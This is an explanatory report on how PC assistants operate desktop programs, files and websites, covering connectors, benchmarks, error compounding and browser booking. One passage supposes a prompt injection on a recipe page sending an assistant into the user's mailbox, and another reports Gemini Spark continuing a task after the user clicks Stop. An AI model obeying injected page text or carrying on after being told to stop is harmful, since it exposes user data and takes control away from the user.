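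An assistant can fill some of these gaps by looking through the user's files and email. Existing folders called "2026-02" and "2026-03" show how the user likes to file things, and an email from last quarter may show the accountant's address and whether the total included tax. Only the user can fill other gaps, such as whether a dinner was for work. The assistant then has to ask or guess, and that choice depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

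Microsoft encountered a small version of this problem while developing Mu. In tests on a mix of real requests, artificial ones and common settings, Mu did best on requests of several words with a clear intent. Microsoft therefore had the Settings box show ordinary search results for very short queries and use the agent only for longer ones. Query length is only a rough guide to whether information is missing, though. "Mute" is clear, but "Increase brightness" is ambiguous if the user has two monitors.

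For cases like the two monitors, Microsoft adjusted the training data to favor the most used settings, which improved the model's guess but didn't teach it to ask. Guessing is reasonable for brightness, where the user sees the result at once and can change it back, but it would be a poor way to choose an accountant. Microsoft's published scores don't show how often Mu recognized that a request was ambiguous. An agent could do well on a test of clear requests and still guess every time something was missing.

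### Misheard words and voice control

Speech adds more uncertainty. "Sum the April receipts" and "some April receipts" sound alike, and so do the names Jon Reid and John Reed, which may both be in the user's address book. A recognizer has to choose one spelling, and if the planning model receives only the text, it can't detect the ambiguity. Background speech could also add words the user never said. Showing the transcript can help the user catch some of these errors, but a person who chose voice to avoid looking at the screen may not read it.

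Microsoft reported in 2025 that people engage with Copilot twice as much by voice as by text. The figure comes from Microsoft's own usage data and doesn't show that voice works better. Keen users may be more likely to choose voice, and repeating a misheard request might count as engagement.

Some disabled people, though, rely on voice to use a PC. Windows already has a separate feature, voice access, that lets someone who can't use a mouse or keyboard click buttons and enter text by speaking, but it generally needs a command for each step. An assistant that could plan the whole receipts errand from one sentence would spare that person dozens of commands. Copilot's "show me how" feature is less useful to them because it leaves the clicking to the user.

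The wake phrase works only in English, although the conversation can continue in other languages, and it can't start a chat while the screen is locked or another app is playing audio. If a screen reader's speech counts as audio, blind users could have trouble starting a chat. The one-minute limit on silence may also be too short for someone who needs time to speak. Typing remains important for people who can't speak or hear. In October 2025, Microsoft said it would soon let testers use text with Copilot Vision, which had worked only by voice.

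## How the assistant operates other programs

To carry out its plan, the assistant has to use other programs. One step of the receipts errand is to put the April total into a draft email to the accountant. The assistant can write the draft through screen control, by operating the mail program's window, or through a connector, by calling a function the mail program provides. The result may look the same to the user, but screen control gives the assistant many more chances to make a mistake.

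### The draft by screen control

From a screenshot of the mail program, the model produces an action such as "click at 112, 86", where the numbers give the position of the "New message" button in pixels. The assistant's software passes the click to the operating system as if it had come from a mouse, waits for the window to respond, and takes another screenshot. The whole draft might go like this:

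1. Click "New message".
2. Click the "To" field.
3. Type the accountant's name.
4. Click the right address in the list of suggestions that drops down.
5. Click the subject line.
6. Type "April receipts".
7. Click the body of the message.
8. Type "The total for April is $382."

Step 4 is probably the riskiest because the list may contain two people with similar names, and its order can change while the model is still using the last screenshot.

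The assistant can also read the accessibility tree, which Windows makes available through an interface called UI Automation. The entry for a button gives its name, its position and whether it is active, so the assistant can find "New message" by name instead of estimating its position from an image. This works only if the program's developer labelled the controls. Some programs draw their own buttons and expose only one large unlabelled rectangle, which neither an assistant nor a screen reader can use to identify the buttons.

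### The draft by connector

A connector for the same mail program might include a function called "create_draft" that takes an address, a subject and a body. The model produces one call with all three filled in. The function returns labelled data, such as a status of "created", the draft's identification number and the address on it. If the address is malformed, it returns an error message.

An assistant that calls a mail program's functions doesn't need to know where any button is, so redesigning the program's window doesn't affect it as long as the functions stay the same. The developer can also offer separate functions for drafting and sending, and the user could then allow only drafting, whereas an assistant that writes the draft by controlling the screen could also click "Send".

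### The Windows registry and Apple's App Intents

Assistants on Windows can find connectors in a list called the On-Device Registry. These connectors are MCP servers, small programs that receive calls in MCP's format and pass them to an app or a system tool. Microsoft explains that developers build the connectors and add them to the registry.

Windows asks the user for permission before it lets an agent run connectors from the registry, and each agent has a settings page where the user can choose which connectors to enable. By default, registered connectors run inside the agent workspace, a separate desktop session for agents. All these features were in test versions of Windows by December 2025.

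A connector can be listed in the registry and still work poorly. The model chooses functions largely by their names and descriptions, which the developers write. If two mail programs both have a function for creating drafts and neither description specifies the account, the assistant may draft a personal email from the user's work address.

Apple's closest equivalent is App Intents, a framework in which developers define the actions their apps can perform, each with named inputs and a result. Siri, the Shortcuts app and the Mac's Spotlight search can all call the same action. For some common kinds of app, such as mail and photos, Apple publishes templates so that every mail app can describe "create a draft" in the same form, which should reduce the confusion over vague descriptions. App Intents are part of the app, so Siri can't use an app this way unless its developer has added them. By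 contrast, anyone can write an MCP server for a program that gives other software some way to control it.

### What each route is good for

The best argument for screen control is that it works with programs that have no connector. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI designed its GPT-6 Astra model to work across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications without a dedicated integration for each one. Most PCs have software that is unlikely ever to get a connector, such as a ten-year-old accounting program or the software that came with a scanner. Microsoft is working on connectors but also supports screen control. According to Windows Blogs' *Build 2026* (2026), its Windows 365 for Agents service provides cloud PCs on which agents open apps, navigate their interfaces and enter data.

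Connectors are usually faster, because one call replaces eight rounds of looking and clicking. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long desktop tasks from the academic research group XLANG Lab, the software paused for three seconds after each action. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, so the pauses alone took about 16 minutes.

Agents can save time by batching, which means taking several actions before the next screenshot. Batching cut Claude Opus 4.8's rounds per task from about 190 to 103, and the model completed slightly more tasks. Batching makes sense for filling in a form, where little changes between one field and the next, but not for choosing from a list of suggested addresses, which can change as the agent types.

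Newer models are also faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took about 40 minutes per task in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra scored higher.

Connectors also suit small models. Microsoft plans to include a small model called Aion 1.0 Plan in Windows on capable PCs, to call tools and manage files offline. It can accept about 32,000 tokens of input. A screenshot often takes up a thousand tokens or more, so a few dozen would fill that space, while the reply to "create_draft" might take up fifty tokens.

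The two routes tend to produce different errors. With screen control, the assistant may click the wrong thing, or click the right thing too late. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a hotel booking page has a pop-up that keeps moving. Agents identified the close button correctly, but it had moved by the time they clicked. Most people would close the pop-up in a second or two. Such errors are part of the reason only 11% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents.

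Using a connector keeps the assistant from clicking in the wrong place or at the wrong time, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from entering a wrong total or the wrong person's address. The assistant also may not find out if a function does more than described, whereas with screen control a warning might appear in the next screenshot.

Software can check an assistant's actions more easily when the assistant uses a connector than when it controls the screen. The connector's record contains the function, the inputs and the reply, so ordinary software can compare the recipient's address with the user's contacts or list every draft from the past week. A record of screen control is mostly pictures and pixel positions, which another AI model would have to interpret. Screen control is easier for people to follow because they can watch it, though this takes patience. Few people would want to read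 a log of function calls, so a good assistant would turn the log into something like "Wrote a draft to Dana Reed, total $382", with a link to the draft. It should also show the full address, since two people may have the same name.

### How well agents operate a desktop

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the best-known test of short tasks, gives an agent a real desktop with ordinary programs on it. In one task, the agent must update a bookkeeping sheet with recent transactions from a folder. A typical task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. At the end, a script checks the files and settings and marks the task as passed or failed. In July 2025 the researchers fixed faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified.

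Scores on OSWorld-Verified roughly doubled between July 2025 and August 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists 43.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet in July 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the screen, and an agent that could also write code had reached 90.2%.

The usual human baseline is 72.4%, which GPT-5.4 passed in March 2026 with 75%, according to Future Humanism (2026). That baseline is weak because it comes from the original 2024 test, before the repairs, and the people tested were computer science students who hadn't practised with the software. An accountant who uses the same spreadsheet program every day would presumably do better.

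The scoring is imperfect too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. Usually the agent had done the task in a way the script didn't accept, and in the other cases the task itself was broken. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many passes were wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scored those. Claude Opus 5 got 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld, so checking only the end result may make agents look somewhat better than they are.

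OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is much closer to real office work. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, a bigger version of the receipts errand, the agent has to submit a travel claim through an old-fashioned expenses website. It has to read the company's rules, find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and look up the employee's details in an earlier claim. An email that changes the claim can arrive halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about one inconsistency in the evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the evidence but got details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong.

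After each run, the scoring software compares the final state of the computer with a set of checkpoints, 27 on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoints that the agent met. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, charts full completion, which requires the agent to meet every checkpoint. Full completion is the better measure for most errands, because an agent that filed every receipt correctly but emailed the wrong total would get a high partial score.

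Steel.dev collects published results. In late November 2026 its list included these:

| System | Completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Sai (Simular) | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not listed | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), run by Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% |
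| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic), best result at the test's release | 20.6% | 54.8% |

The ranking is approximate because Anthropic changed the grading and some tasks for Fable 5.1, while OpenAI and Google used an offline subset of the tasks. The list had no results for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, full completion seems to have risen from about a fifth of tasks to roughly a third or more in five months. Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 but finished fewer tasks, which is another reason not to rely on partial scores.

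In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on work from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The work involved more than operating programs, but the results make it less likely that the latest models can operate them as well as people do.

There is less evidence about Windows itself. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a test called Windows Agent Arena. Their own agent completed 19.5% of the tasks, while an unaided person completed 74.5%. AI companies now mostly report results from OSWorld, which generally come from Linux desktops with LibreOffice in place of Microsoft Office. The skills probably carry over to Windows to a large extent, but an agent that scores 86% on OSWorld won't necessarily do as well on Windows.

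### Using both routes

An assistant that can use both connectors and the screen could call a function where one exists and otherwise click. Microsoft's research on Windows agents has moved in this direction. *UFO* (2024) worked through the interface, using screenshots and Windows' information about the controls. One part of the system chose the application and another operated it. The researchers tested it on only 50 requests in nine programs.

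*UFO2* (2025) added calls to an application's own functions alongside clicks and typing. In the receipts errand, such a system could add up the amounts with a direct call to a spreadsheet program, then click through the scanner's software, which has no functions to call. UFO2 also combines the accessibility data with image recognition, which helps when a developer has left buttons unlabelled. It works on its own virtual desktop, so the user can keep using the mouse. In tests on more than 20 Windows applications, it succeeded more often and worked more efficiently than Operator, OpenAI's screen-control agent at the time.

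Connectors don't help every model equally. OSWorld-MCP gave agents both the screen and a set of MCP tools. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 20.4% of tasks, while Yutori lists it at 9.1% on OSWorld-Verified using the screen alone. Claude 4 Sonnet, with 50 steps, completed 43.3% with the tools and 43.9% without. The two tests are not identical, so small gaps mean little, but the tools appear to have helped o3, which was bad at clicking, and made no clear difference to Claude, which was better at it. The models also underused the tools, and the highest tool invocation rate, the benchmark's measure of how readily a model uses them, was under 37%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing when to use tools.

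Many agents also have a third route: they can write code that changes files directly. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between those and the screen. Code is fast and works even where no connector exists, but it bypasses the application's own checks. In one task, GPT-5.5 was supposed to add new purchases to a spreadsheet, but it edited the file's internal data and overwrote a row it should have left alone. A connector that could only add rows would have prevented this.

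### Why long tasks fail

Small error rates compound over long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then all n steps succeed with probability s^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore fail about a quarter of its 30-step tasks, since 0.99^30 is about 0.74.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
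| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

This also favors connectors. Eight clicks and keystrokes at 99% each give a correct draft 92% of the time, while a single call at 99% gives one 99% of the time. (A call needn't have the same error rate as a click, of course.)

Claude Opus 4.8's results allow a rough check of the formula. It passed 83.5% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, which take about 30 steps, implying a success rate of 99.4% per step. On OSWorld 2.0 it averaged about 190 steps when it took one action at a time, so the formula predicts a completion rate of 0.994^190, or 32%. It completed 18.5%. The tasks are harder in other ways, but part of the shortfall is probably because the steps aren't independent. An agent that forgets a rule early on can fail every later step that depends on it. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents lost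 track of instructions and evidence in this way. In its analysis by task length, no model finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

The formula also underestimates the chance of success because it assumes that every error is permanent. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then fails only if the agent makes an error and doesn't repair it, so the step's chance of success rises from s to 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). With s = 0.99 and r = 0.9, that is 0.999, and the chance of completing a 300-step task correctly rises from 5% to 74%. If the agent repaired only half of its errors, the chance would be 22%.

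The mid-2026 agents in the OSWorld 2.0 analysis each spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. There was probably more to repair, since most tasks were left unfinished. Qian found that genuine failures came more often from poor planning and poor checking than from clicking in the wrong place, so more accurate clicking would fix only a minority of them.

Connectors make some errors easier to notice because they return an explicit message when an address is refused or a folder is missing. A wrong total, such as $430 instead of $382, produces no error message with or without a connector. Rerunning the same model on the same receipts may repeat the mistake, for instance by counting the duplicate restaurant bill again. Comparing the total with the bank statement before the email is sent would be a better check.

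## Sorting, renaming and editing files

Tidying files is a sensible first job for an assistant that acts for the user, because the work is dull and mostly reversible. But mistakes can be easy to miss, because a badly sorted folder can look as neat as a well sorted one, and an edited report or spreadsheet can look finished and still contain a few wrong figures.

### What an assistant can do to a file

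Software could move and rename files in bulk long before it could interpret their contents. Microsoft's *Use the Power Automate plug-in for Windows Copilot (preview)* describes an earlier tool that could add "-final" to the name of every PDF in a folder, or move all the Word documents to another one. The tool opened a dialog so the user could check the folder first. These tasks depend only on file names and types, whereas finding every receipt requires judgments that may be wrong.

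Finding a file doesn't change it, but a copy may leave the PC. In a test version of the Copilot app, clicking on a recent document uploaded it to the chat (Microsoft, *Copilot on Windows semantic search and new homepage*, 2025). Moving or renaming a file doesn't change its contents, but it can break links from other files, such as a spreadsheet that takes figures from it. Converting a file can discard information, so the assistant should keep the original. For example, a logo's transparent background becomes solid when the logo is saved as a JPEG.

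How well an assistant extracts data from a PDF depends on how the PDF was made. A PDF from a billing system usually contains text that software can copy exactly. A scan is only a picture, so a model has to recognize each character and may confuse a 3 with an 8. Tables are hard to extract from both kinds because many PDFs record where each character goes on the page but not which row or column it belongs to.

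Removing duplicates is the riskiest of these jobs because it deletes files. Software can easily find exact copies by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, because files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Neowin's *Copilot on Windows can now work with your local files* gives the example of asking Copilot to straighten several photos and delete the duplicates. But two photos taken a second apart have different hashes, and somebody may be blinking in one of them, so whether they count as duplicates is up to the person who took them.

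### What the user sees

In the November 2025 preview of Copilot Actions, the user chose "Take Action" from a menu, described the job and could attach files or a folder. Copilot then took a few moments to set up its own desktop. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that Copilot needed separate consent to read personal files, even after the user had turned on the Windows setting for agents.

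Neowin notes that the user could watch Copilot work, take over, or do something else between approval prompts. Afterwards, the user could review its work. Microsoft told testers to monitor the agent closely, which is reasonable for an experiment but uses up much of the time the agent is supposed to save.

Herrera reported that Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, said "Copilot now truly understands your PC," but Copilot's new file features were still months away in October 2026.

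The demonstration at Ignite in November 2026 showed what Microsoft calls "local file actions". According to TecStudio, Copilot first opened a window asking for permission to read and change files. The only choices were "Not now" and "Allow for this session", so the user couldn't grant permanent access. Copilot then listed the files as it moved them. It can also rename a batch of files based on their contents.

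A growing list of file names is much easier to follow than a pointer moving on a second desktop. The new version may well use a connector, since Microsoft had already announced one for File Explorer that lets agents manage, organize and retrieve local files with the user's consent.

Copilot could sort files stored online before the PC version was available. Microsoft's *OneDrive Just Got a Major Upgrade* announced in October 2026 that Copilot in OneDrive was generally available and could sort a crowded folder of reports, notes and plans into "a structure that makes sense". Users can also save a process they repeat as a "skill", a text file of instructions for Copilot to follow each time. For example, someone sorting receipts could write that hotel bills should be filed by the date of the stay. Copilot would then not have to guess which date to use, though it could still misread it.

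### Filing the receipts

Suppose it is June 2026 and the user already has folders named "2026-02" and "2026-03". The assistant has searched Downloads and found eight documents that might be receipts.

| File | What it contains | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| scan_0412.pdf | Restaurant bill from April, $48 | Move to 2026-04 |
| scan_0412 (1).pdf | An exact copy of the restaurant bill | Leave in place and report |
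| hotel-invoice.pdf | Booking in March, stay in April, payment in May, $310 | Move to 2026-04 and mention the choice |
| ticket.pdf | Train ticket from April, $12 | Move to 2026-04 |
| Trains\ticket.pdf | Train ticket for the same day, $12 | Move to 2026-04 under a new name |
| INV-881.pdf | Paid software invoice from Sydney, 04/05/2026, $26 | Move to 2026-05 |
| IMG_2207.pdf | Faded fuel receipt | Leave in place and report |
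| plumbing.pdf | Estimate for a repair | Leave in place and report |

The assistant first gets the text of each document. It can copy the text from the hotel's invoice, but the restaurant bill is a scan and requires text recognition. The assistant then looks for evidence of payment, such as the last digits of a card. The plumber's estimate has a company name, a date and a total, like a receipt, but nobody has paid it.

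The assistant then has to choose which of the several dates on the hotel bill to use, so it checks how the user filed earlier bills. The "2026-02" folder contains a bill for a February stay that the user paid in March, which suggests that the user files bills by the date of the stay. One old bill is weak evidence, so the assistant should tell the user what it assumed.

The software invoice could be from April 5 or May 4. Australians usually put the day first, and the company must do so too, because the invoice's due date is 18/05/2026 and there is no eighteenth month. The invoice therefore belongs in May. The assistant then creates folders named "2026-04" and "2026-05" to match the existing ones.

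The assistant moves the first train ticket, but the second, which came from a subfolder, has the same file name. Windows can refuse the move, keep both files under different names, or replace the first ticket with the second, depending on how the assistant's software requests the move. Replacing the first ticket would destroy a receipt, so the assistant should compare the two. They have the same date and price but are for opposite directions, so it saves the second as "ticket (2).pdf". It also records the old name and folder so that the user can undo the move.

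The two restaurant files have the same hash, so one is a copy. The user asked for filing, not deletion, so the copy stays in Downloads.

That leaves the fuel receipt, which has faded so badly that the date is illegible and only the first digit of the amount, a 3, can be read. Windows dates the file April 19, but that may only be the day the user scanned it. Guessing April would clear one more file out of Downloads but might put an expense in the wrong month, so the assistant should leave the file alone.

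At the end, the assistant should report that it moved four receipts totaling $382 to April and one for $26 to May. It should also list the three files it left behind, with a reason for each, and warn that the April total will be too low if the fuel receipt belongs in that month. The user might want to check that before the accountant gets an email.

### Mistakes in a tidy folder

If the assistant had read the date on the Sydney invoice as April 5, the April folder would contain five receipts totalling $408. To find the mistake, the user would have to open that invoice and notice the due date, which is the kind of work they were trying to avoid.

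Omissions are even harder to notice. If Copilot had failed to recognize one of the analysts' reports in the Ignite demonstration, the report would have stayed in Downloads among the other files, and the undo button would not have helped. A list of the documents that Copilot opened and rejected would make the mistake easier to find. For receipts, the assistant could also show the date it used beside the original text, such as "May 4, from 04/05/2026".

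Small error rates compound over a large folder, as they do over a long task. An assistant that files each document correctly 98% of the time has only about a 30% chance of getting a whole folder of 60 right. Spot checks can easily miss a mistake. If one of the 60 documents is misfiled, a user who opens ten at random has a one in six chance of finding it.

Ordinary software can check for lost files by counting them, though a count doesn't catch wrong dates. Of the eight files here, five moved and three stayed, so none disappeared. If the second train ticket had replaced the first, the count would have been one short.

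### Editing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint

When an assistant edits a document, the software typically gives the model the text and some of the structure, such as which lines are headings and which cells contain formulas. The model can produce a new version of the whole document or request one change, such as inserting a table after the second paragraph. A single change should be safer because the software leaves the rest of the document unchanged. When a model rewrites the whole document, it has to reproduce every sentence and number the user wanted to keep.

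Office in Copilot shows the document beside the conversation. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for a launch brief based on research notes. Copilot creates a Word file, which the user can revise by typing "Make the opening more direct" or by editing the text by hand. Colleagues can work in the same file and see changes as they happen. Microsoft promotes having "no separate drafts to reconcile", which is probably an advantage for most documents, but a bad edit also goes straight into the file that colleagues are using.

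Edits made this way appear directly in the document, whereas Word's Track Changes feature marks each insertion and deletion so that someone can accept or reject it. For an important document, a user can turn it on first, then ask Copilot for a small test edit to check whether its changes are marked. Word can also compare the finished document with an earlier version, and OneDrive keeps a version history for these files. Even a small request can change the meaning. For example, making a sentence "more direct" could turn "we may offer refunds" into "we offer refunds".

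PowerPoint has no full equivalent of Track Changes, so the user may have to compare the old and new slides by eye. Numbers need particular care, because a total that Copilot has typed onto a slide won't change when somebody corrects the spreadsheet it came from.

In Excel, the user can check how Copilot arrived at a number if Copilot wrote a formula. Suppose the four April receipts are in cells B2 to B5. The formula =SUM(B2:B5) gives $382. If the formula stops one row early, at B4, it leaves out a train ticket and gives $370, which looks just as plausible. Clicking the cell shows the range, and pressing Ctrl and the grave accent key shows every formula on the sheet. The user can also change one of the amounts and see whether the total changes. If it doesn't, the formula may have missed that row, or Copilot may have entered the total as a plain number.

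These checks matter more as Microsoft adds specialized tools. Microsoft (2026) lists several October additions, including accounting skills and a data-cleaning skill for Copilot in Excel and a legal plug-in for Word. In OneDrive, Copilot can now analyze several spreadsheets together and draw charts from them. A chart based on eleven months of sales can look much like one based on twelve, so the user should check which files Copilot used.

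### What happens after twenty edits

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how well documents stay intact when a model edits them repeatedly. They tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of 310 sets of files from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, film subtitles and Python code. Each set contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing jobs, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

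The researchers paired every editing job with its reverse so that they wouldn't need experts in all 52 fields to judge the edits by hand. In one pair, the model splits a nonprofit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original. The main test had ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits.

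Software then scored how closely the final document matched the original in meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. The table shows the average scores for five of the models. A "large error" is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large error by then |
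|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 74.4% | 66.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The top three lost about 25 points on average. Laban and colleagues describe this as corrupting 25% of the content. That is a little loose, because the score weights some parts of a document more than others, so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

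The models often completed one round trip almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in the next. These large drops accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Someone who checks only the first few edits closely could therefore miss serious damage, since good early edits are little evidence that the next one will be good.

Weaker models mostly deleted content. The strongest ones were more likely to keep an item but get it wrong, so a ledger could have the right number of entries but contain wrong amounts. Counting the entries is a good way to find lost receipts, but it wouldn't reveal these errors.

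The hardest jobs involved splitting, merging and classifying, which are common in bookkeeping. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens but 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Removing unneeded files raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%, so attaching only the relevant file instead of a whole folder is an easy precaution.

Four of the models were also tested with tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse than without the tools, and GPT-5.4 fell to 68.3%. The models tended to write files out themselves instead of using code to make a precise change, and they had more text to keep track of. The test used a basic setup, so a product designed around one program, such as Copilot in Excel, might do better.

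Results varied widely by field. The researchers considered a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models met that standard for Python code, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. An assistant that programmers can trust with their code may therefore still be unreliable with their financial accounts.

DELEGATE-52 is harsher than ordinary use because nobody corrects errors between edits, and few people ask for 20 major changes to one document. It is easier in another way because its documents are plain text, whereas an edit to a Word or Excel file can also damage formatting, charts and links. The tested models are also old now. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026. Current models probably score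 a good deal higher, but large errors would have to become very rare before a user could safely skip checking a tax spreadsheet.

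## Browsing and completing tasks on websites

A hotel booking is often harder to undo than a spreadsheet edit. The user can usually restore an earlier version of the spreadsheet, but the hotel may keep the money if the user cancels. Many websites have no connector, so assistants mostly use screen control on them.

### Copilot in the browser

Microsoft's *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) suggests using Copilot in the Edge browser to compare recipes from several tabs and turn them into a cooking schedule for a kitchen with one oven. In this example Copilot only gives an answer, but Microsoft announced at the same time that Edge could carry out multi-step tasks.

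The Copilot feature that completes tasks on websites is now called Browse with Copilot. The user selects it in the Copilot text box and types a request, such as "Find a table for four on Friday". Copilot works in the current tab or opens another one. It can also read the other tabs in the window, so it could compare three restaurants and then book one. In August 2026, Microsoft was releasing the feature to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States.

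Microsoft's *Copilot Web Actions* describes a separate feature that worked from any desktop browser. In late 2025, the company offered a preview to Premium subscribers outside the European Economic Area. Suggested tasks included ordering flowers, renting a car and booking a cruise. Copilot opened a browser on Microsoft's servers and displayed it in the chat beside a list of its steps. The user could pause Copilot, take control, or replay the steps afterwards.

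### The user's browser or a remote one

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. After someone signs in, the site uses a cookie to recognize that browser, so the person doesn't have to enter the password on every page.

Browse with Copilot runs in the user's own browser and can use its cookies. Microsoft blocks it from saved passwords, autofill data and the Edge wallet, but if the user is already signed in to a store, Copilot can use that account without the password. Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies first or starting with a new browser profile. The new profile seems better, since deleting all cookies signs the user out everywhere.

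The remote browser in Web Actions had none of the user's cookies or passwords, so if a site required an account, the user had to take control and sign in. Microsoft says Copilot took no screenshots while the user was in control. Once the user handed control back, Copilot worked in the signed-in account.

Whether the assistant works in the user's own browser or a new remote one affects how far a mistake can spread. Suppose a prompt injection on a recipe page sends the assistant to the user's email. The mailbox may well be open in the user's own browser, while a new remote browser would show a sign-in page. But the remote browser doesn't make the task itself safer. If the assistant books a nonrefundable room for the wrong week, the user loses the same amount of money in either browser.

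Using the user's own browser is more convenient, which is probably why Microsoft moved in that direction. Windows Latest (2025) found that Copilot in Edge used a plain copy of the browser on a Linux machine in Microsoft's cloud, where it had no information about the user. A new switch appeared to let Copilot use the person's own profile instead.

Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that can browse through Chrome, uses both the browser on the user's PC and a remote one. If the user shuts down the PC halfway through a task, Spark may continue in the remote browser. It may also do so after the user clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel, because that button stops the browsing and Spark then looks for another way to finish. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click "Stop" in Spark's own text box, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

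### Booking a hotel

Suppose a user types, "Book a hotel near the conference center for March 12 to 14, with free cancellation, for under $200 a night." The work could be divided like this:

| Step | What happens | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Enter the place and dates, and filter by price and cancellation policy | Assistant |
| Compare | Open three hotels in separate tabs and read the conditions | Assistant |
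| Sign in | Enter the password for the travel site | User |
| Guest details | Fill in the name, phone number and arrival time | Assistant |
| Payment details | Enter the card number | User |
| Terms | Accept the cancellation rules | User |
| Final purchase | Click "Book now" | User |
| Check | Compare the confirmation with the request | Assistant |

The first hotel is listed at $165 a night, but its page adds a $40 nightly fee, for a total of $205. The second costs $170 and gives no refunds. The third costs $185 with free cancellation until March 10, so the assistant chooses it. The guest details page has a box for $18 travel insurance already ticked, which the assistant should clear because the user didn't ask for insurance.

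With 10% tax, two nights at $185 come to $407, or $203.50 a night. The user never said whether the $200 limit included tax, so the assistant should point this out before the purchase, next to the dates and the cancellation deadline. If the assistant hands back the page with only "Book now" left to click, the user may not read the rest of it.

On many sites a single click accepts the terms and pays, so the user can enter the card number, read the terms and buy the room in one interruption. Signing in is a separate interruption, unless a cookie has already signed the user in. The travel site may also have the user's card on file, in which case blocking the assistant from the browser's wallet doesn't stop it from using that card. If the user is already signed in and the card is on file, the user can stop a bad booking only at the final purchase.

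### When Edge and Chrome hand back

Chrome's equivalent of Browse with Copilot is called auto browse. The two companies' published rules differ in several places:

| Step | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Asks for consent on first use, and may ask about each site | Shows a plan, and the user clicks "Start task" |
| Signing in | Can't use saved passwords | Can sign in through Google Password Manager, with permission |
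| Payment details | Asks the user for them or lets the user take control | May ask the user to take over the transaction |
| Accepting terms | No specific rule | May ask the user to take over |
| Creating an account | No specific rule | May ask the user to take over |
| Submitting a form | No general rule | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Final purchase | Asks for the user's "attention and supervision" | Asks the user to confirm or to complete the step |
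| Banking sites | Asks the user to watch or take control | Asks before opening the site |

Google's rules cover more of the hotel booking, especially the terms. Edge is stricter about passwords, although Google also keeps them from the model by having Password Manager fill them in. Both assistants can use accounts the user is already signed in to.

Edge also has three permission levels, which mostly determine the sites where Copilot must ask before acting. "Light" lets it act on most sites without asking, "Balanced" makes it ask about unfamiliar sites, and "Strict" makes it ask about every site. Under Balanced, Copilot could act on a well-known travel site without asking, so this setting wouldn't protect the user from a wrong date.

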